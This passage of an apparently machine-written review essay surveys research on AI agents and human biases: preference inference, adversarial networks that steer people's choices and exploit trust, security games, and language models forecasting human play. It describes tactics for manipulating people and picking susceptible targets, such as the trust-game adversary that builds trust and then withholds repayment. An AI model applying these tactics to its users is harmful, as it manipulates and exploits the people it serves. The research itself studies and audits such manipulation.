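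The results also depended heavily on which model acted as the delegate. In a game about dividing a fixed sum, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept an average of 83 when it made proposals to GPT-4.1 mini, but only 67 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude was one of the best sellers in the haggling game but a poor buyer. So a person who delegates to escape a bias may acquire a different one, and the company on the other side can often afford the better negotiator.

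### Inferring what a biased person wants

Even a delegate that makes no mistakes needs a goal. If it maximises expected money, it will refuse the phone cover at any price above 10, even for a buyer who could not raise 200 in an emergency and would gladly pay 15. The usual alternative is to infer what people want from their choices, but a delegate that treats every choice as rational will infer that the buyer who keeps the cover at 40 thinks it is worth 40.

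Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, showed that a program can learn a person's preferences better if it models the person's bias. Their example is temptation. A common model of temptation, hyperbolic discounting, divides the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience.

Suppose that Alice leaves home for a vegetarian café six steps away and passes a doughnut shop after four. Let k be 1, and let the doughnut be worth 10 to her and the café V. At home the doughnut counts for 10/5 = 2 and the café for V/7, so she sets out for the café only if V is above 14. One step from the doughnut shop, the doughnut counts for 10/2 = 5 and the café for V/4, so she gives in and eats the doughnut only if V is below 20. If her walk ends in the doughnut shop, an observer can conclude that she values the café between 1.4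 and 2 times as much as the doughnut.

The program doesn't know k, or even whether Alice is subject to temptation. She might not have known that there was a closer doughnut shop, or she might have chosen at random. It therefore considers many combinations of wants, beliefs and biases, and weighs them by Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{wants, beliefs, bias} \mid \text{choices}) \;\propto\; P(\text{choices} \mid \text{wants, beliefs, bias}) \times P(\text{wants, beliefs, bias})$$

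Evans and colleagues gave the program three walks by the same person, two ending at a doughnut shop and one at the café after a detour that avoided temptation. The program assigned a probability of 0.59 to the person preferring the café, whereas a version that did not model temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same walks, 54 per cent said the person preferred the café. This is weak support, because the margin of error is 7 points and the result is therefore consistent with an even split. Agreement with human judges also shows only that the program's inferences about other people match those people make, which may be wrong.

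### Why behaviour alone is not enough

The program could separate wants from bias because Evans and colleagues specified which biases to look for. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that some such assumption is unavoidable. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any R, some p produces that behaviour from that R.

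The phone buyer declines the cover at 40 as an extra and keeps it at 40 when it is already in the basket. Here are three explanations that fit both choices perfectly:

| What the buyer wants | How the buyer decides | What a helpful agent would do |
|---|---|---|
| Protection at a fair price | Sensibly, but reluctant to give up what is in the basket | Take the cover out |
| To do exactly what they did | Flawlessly | Leave everything as it is |
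| To lose money and go unprotected | By aiming at the opposite of what they want, with the same reluctance | Find them a worse deal |

More data won't help, since each explanation can be extended to fit whatever the buyer does next. Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do in such cases, doesn't help either. The explanation that the buyer wanted to do exactly what they did is about as simple as possible, and reversing both the wants and the planner in an explanation barely lengthens it. They argue, less formally, that the sensible account is more complicated than the simplest ones because it has to specify the size of every bias.

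An observer therefore needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Some are hard to dispute, such as the assumption that phone buyers don't want to lose money. People rely on shared assumptions like this whenever they judge one another's mistakes.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to make as few assumptions as possible. They trained a neural network to learn how simulated people planned, given either some tasks with known goals or the assumption that people plan fairly well. Learning the bias worked better than assuming the wrong one. But the network planned less accurately than an exact method, and this loss of accuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the bias.

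More specific assumptions allow stronger conclusions. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) assumes that a quick system and a deliberate one both influence every choice. Under that model, an analyst can recover the deliberate system's ranking from choices among two and three options. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) shows that an observer can learn exactly how a person trades off two kinds of mistake from choices made under uncertainty, even if the person decides imperfectly.

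An agent can also intervene instead of only watching. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study a user who repeatedly picks between options that succeed or fail. Suppose an option succeeds 60 per cent of the time, and the user mistakes a quarter of its failures for successes. The user perceives a success rate of 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7 and behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose option succeeds 70 per cent of the time, so an observer who sees only the choices can never tell the two users apart.

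If the bias depends on what the user already believes, the observer can expose it by making the option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on the option, while a user with strong confirmation bias explains the failures away and keeps choosing it. Most customers would not welcome this test, and a seller could use it just as well to find people who ignore bad results.

Azaria, in *Irrational, but Adaptive and Goal Oriented*, suggests a gentler way to learn people's goals: asking them why they acted as they did. Their answers provide evidence that their behaviour doesn't, such as the savers' statement that they save too little. But Azaria warns that people may not know their own goals, or may misstate them to get better treatment.

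### Is loss aversion a mistake?

Whether an agent helps or harms a person by overriding their loss aversion depends on whether they misjudge how bad losses will feel or really do feel them more strongly than gains. A person might refuse an even chance to win 110 or lose 100. An agent acting for them to maximise expected money would accept the bet, which earns 5 on average. If the person refused because they overestimated how bad losing would feel, accepting helps them. If losing really does hurt twice as much as an equal gain pleases, the bet is worth 0.5 × 110 − 0.5 × 200 = −45 to them, and they were right to refuse.

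Oprea's experiment, in which people distorted riskless amounts much as they distorted gambles, supports the view that loss aversion is largely a mistake. However, some participants understood the questions and still avoided losses, which is evidence against that view. The phone cover example also suggests a mistake, since the most the buyer will pay rises from 16.50 to 42.50 merely because the cover starts in the basket. Sher and colleagues (2022) point out that people may choose differently when options are presented differently without making an error, if the presentation itself carries information. A buyer could reasonably take a cover in the basket as a sign that most people need one. But if the shop put it there because it was profitable, that reasoning would hardly justify the purchase.

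Asking people whether they endorse their own choices may not settle whether those choices are biased. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study of the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people violate expected utility. Participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds when the experimenters argued for a particular answer.

Economists face the same question when they judge policies. Reck and Seibold (2026), in *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence*, separate the direct effect of moving a reference point from the effect of the resulting changes in behaviour. If loss aversion is a preference, a higher reference point can make people feel worse off even if they do nothing differently. If it is a bias, that feeling may not count, and the policy is judged by whether people now choose better. In data on German workers, they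 find that a small increase in the normal retirement age makes people better off overall, while the effect of paying people to retire later is ambiguous. An earlier version of the paper says that the verdict on price changes depends strongly on whether one calls reference dependence a bias, so better data on workers' behaviour alone would not settle it.

An agent can sometimes help without taking a side. Suppose it takes the bet 100 times and reports only the total. The average total is a gain of 500, with about a 31 per cent chance of a net loss. Even if a net loss counts double, the series is worth about +284 to the person who rightly refused a single bet. This works only if the person can afford a bad run and doesn't ask for the result of each bet.

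### When correction leaves a person worse off

Removing a bias changes how a person plays, and other players respond. People also adapt to the agent itself. In Azaria's example, if a self-driving car always stops for pedestrians on a highway, people may start crossing highways. An agent built on records of how people behaved before it arrived will not predict this change.

The other player can also respond to a correction. A responder who rejects any offer below 30 would accept 1 if a correction removed the anger. Ochs's game is a less obvious case. The person wins 4 if both players choose A and 1 if both choose B, while the AI wins 1 if they differ. A loss-averse person who regards the smaller prize as normal averages 0.87 in equilibrium, because the AI has to choose A a quarter of the time to keep that person indifferent between A and B.

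Now suppose a well-meaning assistant removes the person's bias. If the AI still chooses A a quarter of the time, choosing A earns the person 4 × 0.25 = 1 on average and choosing B earns 0.75, so the corrected person always chooses A. But the AI then does better by choosing B, so it chooses A less often. In the new equilibrium, the AI chooses A only a fifth of the time and the person averages 0.80, less than before the correction.

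For a person whose reference point is zero, the same correction raises the equilibrium average from 0.68 to 0.80. The assistant would have to know the person's reference point to predict which will happen. It could not rely on a short trial to find out, because the correction would look like a success for both people in the first few rounds, before the AI adjusts.

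## Can a machine predict and steer real people?

An agent can exploit or correct a bias only if it can predict how a person will respond to what it does. The exploiters in Blum and Dutz's theorems could do this because their opponents always followed a fixed rule. Real people are less consistent, so a machine has to learn their behaviour from records of what they did, and what it learns has to apply to people outside those records.

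### An adversary trained on human choices

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, tested this with an algorithm whose only purpose was to push people towards behaviour the researchers had chosen. They built it in three steps:

1. They collected records of people doing a task under ordinary conditions and fitted a learner model to them. This was a small neural network that took a person's choices and rewards so far and gave the probability of each possible next choice.
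2. They froze the learner model and trained an adversary against it by reinforcement learning. The adversary controlled what the simulated person saw or earned, and it scored whenever the simulated person behaved as the researchers wanted.
3. They put the adversary in charge of the task for new, real people. In two of the three experiments the learner model ran in the background and followed each person's choices, so that the adversary could adapt to them.

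Training the adversary on people directly would have taken far too long, since it needed hundreds of thousands of practice steps.

In the simplest experiment, each person chose between two squares 100 times. After each choice, they saw a smiley face if they had earned one cent and a sad face if they had earned nothing. Before each round, the adversary decided whether each square would pay, aiming to make people choose one square, the target, as often as possible. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the session, so it could not make the target pay every time. Because the two squares had equal rewards, the natural baseline is an even split of choices.

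Dezfouli and colleagues fitted the learner model to 484 people and tested the adversary on 157 others. The 157 chose the target 70 per cent of the time.

The researchers ran the adversary against the learner model to see how it did this. It usually began with a run of rewards on the target. Once the simulated person was choosing the target most of the time, it began placing rewards on the other square, where the person was unlikely to find them. Someone who chooses the target 90 per cent of the time has only a 10 per cent chance of finding a reward on the other square. If the adversary could place all 25 of that square's rewards at such moments, the person would find 2.5 of them on average, compared with 12.5 for someone who chose evenly. The adversary also placed rewards on the target less often once the habit had formed, which saved some for later. When the person began to drift away from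 the target, it briefly placed rewards there more often to bring them back.

One simulated person tended to try the other square once, find nothing, and go straight back to the target. Each time, the adversary put a reward on the other square just after the person had left it.

### Inducing errors and building trust

In the second task, people had to press the space bar when a common shape appeared and hold back when a rare one did. The rare shape appeared in 10 per cent of the 350 trials. The adversary was much more limited than in the first task, because it could change only the order of the shapes and received no information about the person's responses. People made an average of 11.7 errors under the adversary's ordering, 23 per cent more than the 9.5 they made when the order was random.

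The learner model was based on 770 people, who made more mistakes on the rare shape later in the task. The adversary therefore put more of the rare shapes towards the end. It could not put them all there, because people would then have had to stay alert only briefly. The increase in errors was modest, but the adversary produced it in 139 people without any information about them as individuals.

The last experiment was a trust game with ten rounds. In each round the person, as investor, received 20 units and could send any part of them to a trustee. The amount sent was tripled, and the trustee chose how much to return. For example, if the person sent 10, the trustee received 30, and returning a third of that left both with 20. The adversary played the trustee and could return 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent.

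People invest even though, by the usual argument from game theory, nobody should invest anything with a purely selfish trustee. Such a trustee repays nothing in round ten, the last round, so the investor sends nothing then, which removes the trustee's reason to repay in round nine, and so on back to the first round. In the 232 records behind the learner model, people generally invested more after the trustee had returned a larger share.

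Dezfouli and colleagues trained one adversary to earn as much as possible. It repaid generously in the early rounds, cut repayments sharply once people trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. If somebody invested very little early on, it sometimes sent back as much as 75 per cent to encourage them. Against 209 people, it earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random.

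The researchers used the same learner model to train another adversary to make the two players' total earnings as equal as possible. It repaid more, and the 155 people who played it invested more as the rounds went by. The gap in earnings was smaller than with either the random trustee or the selfish adversary. This adversary also had to steer people, because an investor who sends less than 5 units finishes the round ahead even if the trustee repays nothing. It therefore made high repayments early to encourage larger investments, which it could then split evenly.

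### From simulated people to real ones

In the task with two squares, the adversary got the learner model to choose the target 76.4 per cent of the time and real people to choose it 70 per cent of the time. Measured from the 50 per cent baseline, its effect on people was about three-quarters of its effect on the model. Both adversaries in the trust game also did slightly worse with people than in simulation.

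Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the people they tested may have differed from the people whose records they used. More generally, an adversary creates situations that rarely occur in ordinary records, so the learner model has to extrapolate to predict what people would do in them. An adversary that searches for the most effective sequence of rewards will also tend to find sequences whose effect the model overestimates. Dezfouli and colleagues tried to limit this by keeping the networks small. According to their *Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, the learner models of people had between 3 and 10 cells each, with the smallest in the trust game.

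The researchers also replaced the people with Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of each option's value and favours the higher one. They fitted a learner model to records of 1,000 simulated Q-learners and trained a new adversary against that model. The adversary achieved 73.8 per cent against the learner model and 73.4 per cent against Q-learning, so its performance barely dropped when the records came from the same source as the test.

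Training the adversary for the wrong kind of learner reduced its influence far more. The adversary trained for people got Q-learners to choose the target only 55.2 per cent of the time, and the adversary trained for Q-learners got the learner model of people to choose it 58.1 per cent of the time. Most of the adversary's influence therefore depended on knowing how its particular opponent learned. Economists and psychologists often use Q-learning to describe human behaviour, but an agent that relied on that description here would have lost most of its influence.

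### Does steering need a model at all?

Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, set up a competition to find out whether quantitative models influence people's choices better than qualitative psychological principles do. They called the use of such models choice engineering and the use of such principles choice architecture. The competition used the task that Dezfouli and colleagues had borrowed from them, with two options, 100 rounds and 25 rewards for each option. Entrants could submit a schedule of rewards fixed in advance or a program that adjusted the rewards as the person played.

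A rule of thumb for this task is that first impressions count, so the rewards on the target should come at the start and the others at the end. Dan and Loewenstein compared this schedule with ones that they had optimised by computer, using Q-learning as the simulated person:

| How the rewards were planned | Fixed in advance | Adjusted during play |
|---|---|---|
| By the correct model of the chooser | 64% | 70% |
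| By a different model of the chooser | 53% | 52% |
| By the rule of thumb | 55% | not given |

Using a model to adjust to the person's choices worked better than the rule of thumb when the model was right, but worse when it was wrong.

RaCaS, the program that won the competition with real people, was based on the idea that people like to find a pattern and keep following it (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025, *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*). It did not use a quantitative model of learning. The program rewarded every second choice of the target at first, then every third, fourth and fifth, before making the rewards more frequent again. If a person tried the other option, the pattern stopped until they went back to the target and stayed there. The program placed most of the other option's rewards at moments when the person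 was busy confirming the pattern, and the rest at the end.

The organisers recruited 3,521 people and paired each with one entry. The 262 who faced RaCaS chose the target 69.8 per cent of the time. This was the strongest effect in the competition and almost exactly the rate that Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary had achieved in its own experiment. The two programs faced different samples of people, so the comparison is only approximate.

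The RaCaS team also entered fixed schedules based on first impressions and on hiding the other option's rewards. *Behind RaCaS*, a first-hand account of the project, reports that their best fixed schedule scored roughly 64 per cent, which was not significantly different from the winner of that track. Adjusting to each person therefore added about 6 points, much as it had in Dan and Loewenstein's simulations.

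These results support the claim that agents can steer people, although a clever idea about psychology worked as well as a neural network trained on hundreds of records. But the network learned its tactics without being given that idea, and the same method worked on two other tasks, so a company would not need to employ a psychologist for each new product.

RaCaS also affected how many rewards people collected. They averaged about 25, no more than someone choosing at random would get. Those who chose each option between 40 and 60 per cent of the time averaged 28, and the rest averaged 24.6. The program's designers gained nothing from the difference, so the steering left people with fewer rewards but did not exploit them.

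The size of the effect depends heavily on the setting. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that puts the average effect of nudges at 0.04 standard deviations after correcting for publication bias. The effect of RaCaS was 1.16. But RaCaS controlled whether every choice was rewarded, whereas a typical nudge changes one form or one display. An app that hands out points or discounts has similar control. A phone shop has less, because it cannot control when a customer's screen breaks.

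### Who can be steered?

An average of 70 per cent could mean that everyone was pushed a little or that some people were pushed a lot. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues looked at individual differences in the two-option and rare-shape tasks. They replaced the earlier learner models with four-unit networks, which are small enough for a researcher to inspect.

They examined the networks' fixed points, the states a network settles into if the same thing keeps happening. When a person in the choice task kept choosing one option and never got a reward, the value of the fixed point was −0.24 under ordinary conditions and +1.11 under the adversary. If these values are log-odds of repeating the choice, they correspond to probabilities of about 44 and 75 per cent. People would normally tend to move away from an option that kept failing, but under the adversary they tended to stay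 with it. George and colleagues report that the fixed points for rewarded choices did not change significantly, so the adversary worked mainly by changing how people responded to getting no reward. This fits its tactic of rewarding the target option less often once a habit had formed.

George and colleagues also found that a person's fixed point at baseline predicted how far the adversary would move them, with a correlation of −0.60. They classified 36 per cent of people as resistant, and these people were close to indifferent at baseline. If these findings hold up, an agent could identify the easiest targets from ordinary records before trying to influence anyone. The researchers propose using the same measurements to audit systems for manipulation.

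A correlation of −0.60 accounts for only 36 per cent of the variation in susceptibility. Part of the correlation may also be an artefact. If a chance error makes someone's baseline look too low, their later movement will look too large, and this alone produces a negative correlation. The fitted slope was −0.86, so people who started one unit lower moved 0.86 units further, and nearly everyone ended up in about the same place. Either genuine convergence or a noisy baseline would produce that slope. An agent that selected its targets by their baselines would have to test the prediction on new people.

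### Planning against human attackers

Security agencies have used game theory against human opponents for much longer. In a security game, a defender has to protect many targets with few guards. The defender first commits to a random patrol schedule, and an attacker who has watched the patrols then chooses where to strike. *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games* (Żychowski and Mańdziuk, 2021) lists systems that schedule dog patrols at Los Angeles airport, fare inspections on the city's metro, Coast Guard patrols in Boston harbour and ranger patrols in a Ugandan national park. The aim here is to use an attacker's biases against them, and few people would object.

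The early systems assumed a perfectly rational attacker. Researchers then turned to quantal response, in which the attacker usually picks the better targets but makes errors. A further version, called subjective utility quantal response, also changes what the attacker is trying to maximise. De Nittis and Trovò (2018), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games*, describe it. Each target t gets a score

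$$S_t = w_1 x_t + w_2 R_t + w_3 P_t$$

where x is the probability that a guard is there, R is the attacker's reward for success and P is the penalty for being caught. The probability of an attack on target t is then

$$q_t = \frac{e^{S_t}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}}$$

A rational attacker would multiply each outcome by its probability. This attacker just adds up the features of the target with a weight for each, as someone might when comparing sites at a glance. The defender estimates the weights from past attacks, choosing the values that make those attacks most likely. It then looks for the patrol probabilities that maximise

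$$\sum_t q_t \left[x_t R^d_t + (1 - x_t) P^d_t\right]$$

where R^d is the defender's payoff if a guard is at the target when the attack comes and P^d the payoff if not. The probabilities cannot add up to more than the number of guards.

Suppose a park has one ranger and two sites. A poacher gains 10 at site A or 5 at site B if the ranger is elsewhere, and nothing if caught. The park loses whatever the poacher gains. Against a rational poacher, the ranger should be at A two-thirds of the time and at B the rest. The poacher then gains 3.33 on average at either site, and the park loses the same amount.

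If the poacher's weights are instead −4 for the ranger's presence and 0.4 for the reward, and the ranger is at A two-thirds of the time, the poacher still goes there 66 per cent of the time because the larger reward counts for so much. If the ranger spends three-quarters of the time at A, the poacher picks each site half the time and the park's average loss falls to 3.13. But if the model is wrong and the poacher is rational, every attack will be on site B and the park will lose 3.75, an increase larger than the saving it would make if the model were right.

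One response to this risk is to do without a model of human behaviour. A method called MATCH starts from the attacker's best target and limits how much the defender can suffer if the attacker chooses a different one. If the limit is set at 0.5 and the attacker picks a target that is worse for the attacker by 2, the defender may end up worse off by no more than 1. This rules out some patrols that would do better against a perfectly rational attacker, so the defender gives up some payoff for protection against surprises. (The limit matters only when the two sides value the targets differently. In the park, any mistake by the poacher helps the ranger.)

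De Nittis and Trovò rate MATCH as the best algorithm up to 2013, ahead of the models of human error then available. Subjective utility quantal response, which appeared that year, predicted people's choices more accurately than a model based on expected payoffs.

It ran into trouble when the same people attacked repeatedly. When researchers fitted it to data from these experiments, the weight on the guard's presence came out positive every time, as though people were attracted to well-guarded targets. In fact they avoided the most heavily guarded ones and attacked those with moderate to very low protection. A newer model, SHARP, solved this by letting people misjudge the probabilities, using the curve

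$$f(p) = \frac{\delta p^{\gamma}}{\delta p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}}$$

The fitted curve had γ above 1, so people gave low and medium probabilities too little weight and high ones too much. With γ = 2 and δ = 1, for instance, a 20 per cent chance of meeting a guard counts as about 6 per cent. Under the standard prospect-theory parameters, a 20 per cent chance of a loss counts as 26 per cent. An agent that used those parameters to model people would have predicted the error in the wrong direction.

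SHARP also accounts for how people learn between rounds. Attackers who had succeeded against one kind of target tended to choose a similar one in the next round, and those who had failed tended to avoid similar targets. This resembles the win-stay lose-shift habit in rock-paper-scissors, and the defender can use this pattern to predict attackers' next choices.

Random errors make a person's next move harder to guess, but they can make the person's preferences easier to infer. Perrault, Wilder and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games*, point out that a perfectly rational attacker who faces the same patrols reveals only a favourite target. An attacker who makes errors eventually attacks the others too, and the defender can infer from the frequencies how much each target is worth to the attacker.

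Perrault and colleagues also questioned whether the defender needs generally accurate predictions. Suppose there are three targets and one guard, and the attacker values the targets at 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. A defender who estimates 0.5, 0.5 and 0 is wrong about all three but still makes the best choice, splitting the guard's time between the first two. So the researchers trained a network directly to produce a defence with a high payoff, instead of training it to predict attacks and then planning the defence.

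They tested this on human attacks that Nguyen and colleagues recorded in 2013, with 30 to 45 attacks in each of 88 games, half with 8 targets and half with 24. Across different amounts of training data, the new method's largest gain over the standard one was 28 per cent in the 8-target games and 66 per cent in the 24-target games. Its predictions were 2 to 20 per cent worse on the usual measure of accuracy, but it still did better because its errors were mostly about targets that mattered little.

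Nobody attacked the new defences, though, so the researchers calculated how people would have responded, using a subjective-utility model fitted to the same experiments. As with the adversary for the two squares, some of the gain might disappear when real people respond.

Żychowski and Mańdziuk see no consensus on which model of an attacker is right, and propose a network that learns the defender's payoff directly from past games, without assuming any particular bias. They trained it on 5,000 simulated examples per game. With 128 targets and a single time step, its average error was 0.10 when the attacker followed quantal response and 0.23 when the attacker followed prospect theory, on payoffs that ranged from −1 to 1. They suggest that prospect theory is harder to learn because it distorts both probabilities and payoffs. All the attackers were simulated, so these results measure how well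 the network learns a formula and provide little evidence about real people.

### How well language models predict human play

A learner model needs records of people doing the task, but a language model might not, because its training text already contains a great deal about how people behave. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) tested this on 10,050 human decisions by comparing 120 pairs of openly available models. Each pair consisted of a base model, trained only to predict text, and an aligned version, trained further to give answers people approve of.

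The decisions came from games with several rounds. People bargained over a sum of money, decided whether to believe a seller's claims about a product, negotiated a price, or played the prisoner's dilemma and a coordination game ten times. Their opponents were language models or strategies taken from one. Nobody told the players this in the first three kinds of game, and in the other two they knew only that they might face an artificial agent.

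The researchers gave each model the rules and the history of a game and read off the probability it assigned to each possible decision. They then counted which model in each pair had the higher correlation with what people did. They also tested the models on single-round decisions, including the 2,416 one-shot games that Zhu and colleagues had collected:

| Decisions | Base model better | Aligned model better |
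|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Believing a seller | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiating a price | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated two-action games | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models won 213 of the 235 comparisons in games with several rounds, and aligned models won most of the others. The same reversal occurred within games. In bargaining, the aligned model predicted the opening round better in 61 pairs and the base model in 32, but from the second round onwards the base model was better in 82 pairs and the aligned model in 4.

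Shapira and colleagues attribute this to what alignment rewards. In its standard form, the training multiplies the base model's probability of each answer by a factor that grows with the answer's rating:

$$\pi^*(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

Here π₀ is the base model's probability, r is the rating and β controls how strongly the rating counts. Suppose the base model gives an insulted bargainer a 30 per cent chance of rejecting an offer out of spite and a 70 per cent chance of accepting it. If raters score acceptance one point higher and β is 0.5, the chance of rejection falls to about 5 per cent. Training the aligned model on what people approve of therefore shifts its forecast of what they will do. Spite, bluffing and retaliation build up over several rounds, which would explain why the base models' advantage appears only once a game has some history.

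In one-shot games, people play closer to what game theory predicts. Their choices correlated at 0.62 with the mixed Nash equilibrium, and aligned models' predictions correlated with it more strongly than base models' did (0.41 against 0.28). The aligned models may also have been helped by how common such games are in textbooks. Either way, their success in these games is evidence against the simplest alternative explanation, that alignment just damages a model's abilities.

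Changing the instructions did not close the gap. Across ten wordings of the task in bargaining and negotiation, base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons. They still won 105 to 3 when the models were told to predict what a human would do, and 100 to 6 when the models were told to be selfish.

These counts show which model predicted better, not how well either did. The researchers dropped about half of the 480 possible comparisons (120 pairs in each of four kinds of game) because at least one model put too little probability on the permitted answers, or because both had a correlation below 0.3 with people's decisions. Some of the weakness in these correlations is unavoidable. If half of the decisions have an 80 per cent chance of being "accept" and the other half a 20 per cent chance, a forecaster who knows these probabilities exactly will still reach a correlation of only 0.6.

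The base models' advantage over the aligned ones grew with model size in bargaining, negotiation and the repeated games, but the comparison covers only models whose developers have released both versions. Outsiders can use only the aligned version of most of the strongest models, and it is probably worse than the base version at forecasting a long negotiation. The developer has both, and could use the base model to predict a customer's next move while the aligned model talks to the customer.

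## Does bias lower a person's payoff against an AI agent?

Being predictable does not by itself cost a person money. RaCaS steered people without earning anything from them, and in Ochs's game a biased person can earn less or more than an unbiased one, depending on the reference point. To find out whether biased players lose to AI agents, researchers have to have the two play each other and compare their earnings. Waldner and colleagues did this with simulated players, and other researchers have done it with real people in different games.

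### A simulation with three kinds of player

In the simulation, two players play a game 50,000 times, each choosing between two actions. The AI agent uses Q-learning and moves its score for an action 1 per cent of the way towards each new result. It tries actions at random in 30 per cent of rounds at first and less often later.

The second kind of player, the "learning human", is a modified Q-learner. It keeps a score for every combination of its own action and the opponent's. It also estimates the probability of each opponent action, mostly from roughly the last 20 rounds. Before choosing, it applies the 1992 prospect-theory formulas to these scores and probabilities. Its reference point is based on its own past payoffs, the opponent's past payoffs, or the payoff it expects.

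The "aware human" knows the payoffs from the start and never learns. It works out the opponent's best reply to each of its own actions, then picks the action with the highest payoff for itself, given that reply.

Waldner and colleagues ran every pairing of these players in seven games, with and without memory. A player with memory can respond differently to each of the 16 possible outcomes of the last two rounds, while a player without memory treats every round alike. The results cover the last 5,000 rounds, when the players' behaviour had mostly stabilised.

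### Who came out ahead

In battle of the sexes, both players want to choose the same action, but each has a different favourite:

| | Column chooses A | Column chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Row chooses A | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Row chooses B | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

In this version of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, both get 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither does, both get −10.

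In five of the games, the learning player did as follows against the AI agent:

| Game | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | both defect | both defect |
| Stag hunt | both hunt the stag, or both hunt hares under one reference point | mostly the stag, mixed play under one reference point |
| Matching pennies | learning player ahead | about even, except that the AI is 10 per cent ahead under one reference point |
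| Chicken | learning player ahead under two of the three reference points | about even under two reference points |
| Battle of the sexes | AI ahead | even or AI ahead |

The biased learning player was at a clear disadvantage only in battle of the sexes. Without memory, under two of the reference points, it gave way to the AI's preferred outcome nine times out of ten and otherwise held out for its own. It earned an average of 1.8 a round, and the AI earned 2.7. If it had always given way, they would have earned 2 and 3, so holding out lowered its own payoff by 0.2 and the AI's by 0.3.

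Waldner and colleagues attribute this to diminishing sensitivity, because both actions scored so far above the reference point that their scores barely differed. But diminishing sensitivity alone can't make a player choose the worse action, since the better one still scores higher. The likelier cause is a rule in the program that treats two scores within 0.1 of each other as a tie and then chooses almost at random. If about a fifth of the rounds counted as ties, the player would choose the worse action in about a tenth of all rounds.

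With memory, the result depended on who played row. When the AI played row, it got its favourite outcome every time. When the learning player played row with the same two reference points, both players chose each action about half the time. The two roles are mirror images, so a player's bias should have the same effect in either. The difference probably comes from how the program handles the order of the actions, since the row player's favourite is listed first.

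In Chicken with memory, the biased player coordinated rather well. In some pairs, each player drove on in about 40 per cent of rounds. Two players who did that independently would crash in 16 per cent of rounds and average a payoff of −1.6. Under two of the reference points, however, the learners' payoffs settled near zero, probably because they had learned to take turns.

### Choices that changed in Ochs's game

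Prospect theory affected the most choices in Ochs's game, where the row player wins 4 if both choose A and 1 if both choose B, and the column player wins 1 if they differ. Without memory, and under two of the reference points, it made nearly half of the learning player's choices differ from those that average payoffs alone would have favoured. The rates that Waldner and colleagues give for other games approach 10 per cent in matching pennies and exceed 7 per cent in Chicken, so the effect in Ochs's game is larger by a factor of roughly five, not the two orders of magnitude they report.

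Bias can change a person's choice without lowering their payoff much. With a reference point of zero, a biased row player and an unbiased one choose differently only when the column player chooses A between 12 and 20 per cent of the time. The biased choice lowers the row player's expected payoff by about 0.40 a round at 12 per cent, and by nothing at 20 per cent, where the two actions have the same expected payoff.

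What the players earned depends on where their choices settled, and without memory they settled around a few points. If each player chooses independently, the averages are:

| Row chooses A | Column chooses A | Row's payoff | Column's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% (ordinary equilibrium) | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 50% | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 10% | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 10% | 0.50 | 0.74 |

The result in the last line occurred when players compared their own payoffs with the opponent's. If the biased player plays row and the AI plays column, this result is exploitation, because the biased player loses 0.30 and the AI gains 0.24. In the line above it, the row player loses 0.15 and nobody gains. None of the pairings reached the equilibrium in beliefs that Leclerc calculated, in which the column player chooses A about 5 per cent of the time.

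In the game printed as Crawford's, every pairing settled on fixed actions. That game has a pure equilibrium, so it cannot be an example of a game in which biased players have no equilibrium. The row player's first action gives a higher payoff whatever the column player does (2 rather than 0, or 0 rather than −1), so any competent learner, biased or not, should end up choosing it. Waldner and colleagues suggest that learning noise kept the two AI agents from an even mixture, but that mixture is not an equilibrium of this game.

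### Why the aware player did so well

The aware player got its favourite outcome against every learner in Battle of the Sexes and had a large advantage over them in Chicken. But its bias never affects what it does, so these results are not evidence that a well-informed person can do well against an AI agent despite being biased.

Here is the calculation it makes in each game, from the row player's side:

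| Game | Payoff after the best reply to the first action | Payoff after the best reply to the second action | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | −3 (cooperate) | −2 (defect) | defect |
| Stag hunt | 3 (stag) | 1 (hare) | stag |
| Battle of the sexes | 3 | 2 | A |
| Chicken | −1 (swerve) | 1 (drive on) | drive on |
| Crawford's, as printed | 0 | −1 | A |
| Matching pennies | 0 | 0 | tie |
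| Ochs's | 0 | 0 | tie |

The player is certain of the reply, so probability weighting has no effect. It applies the prospect-theory value function to the payoffs, but that function always gives a larger payoff a larger value, whatever the reference point. A player that maximised its average monetary payoff would therefore make the same choices in all seven games.

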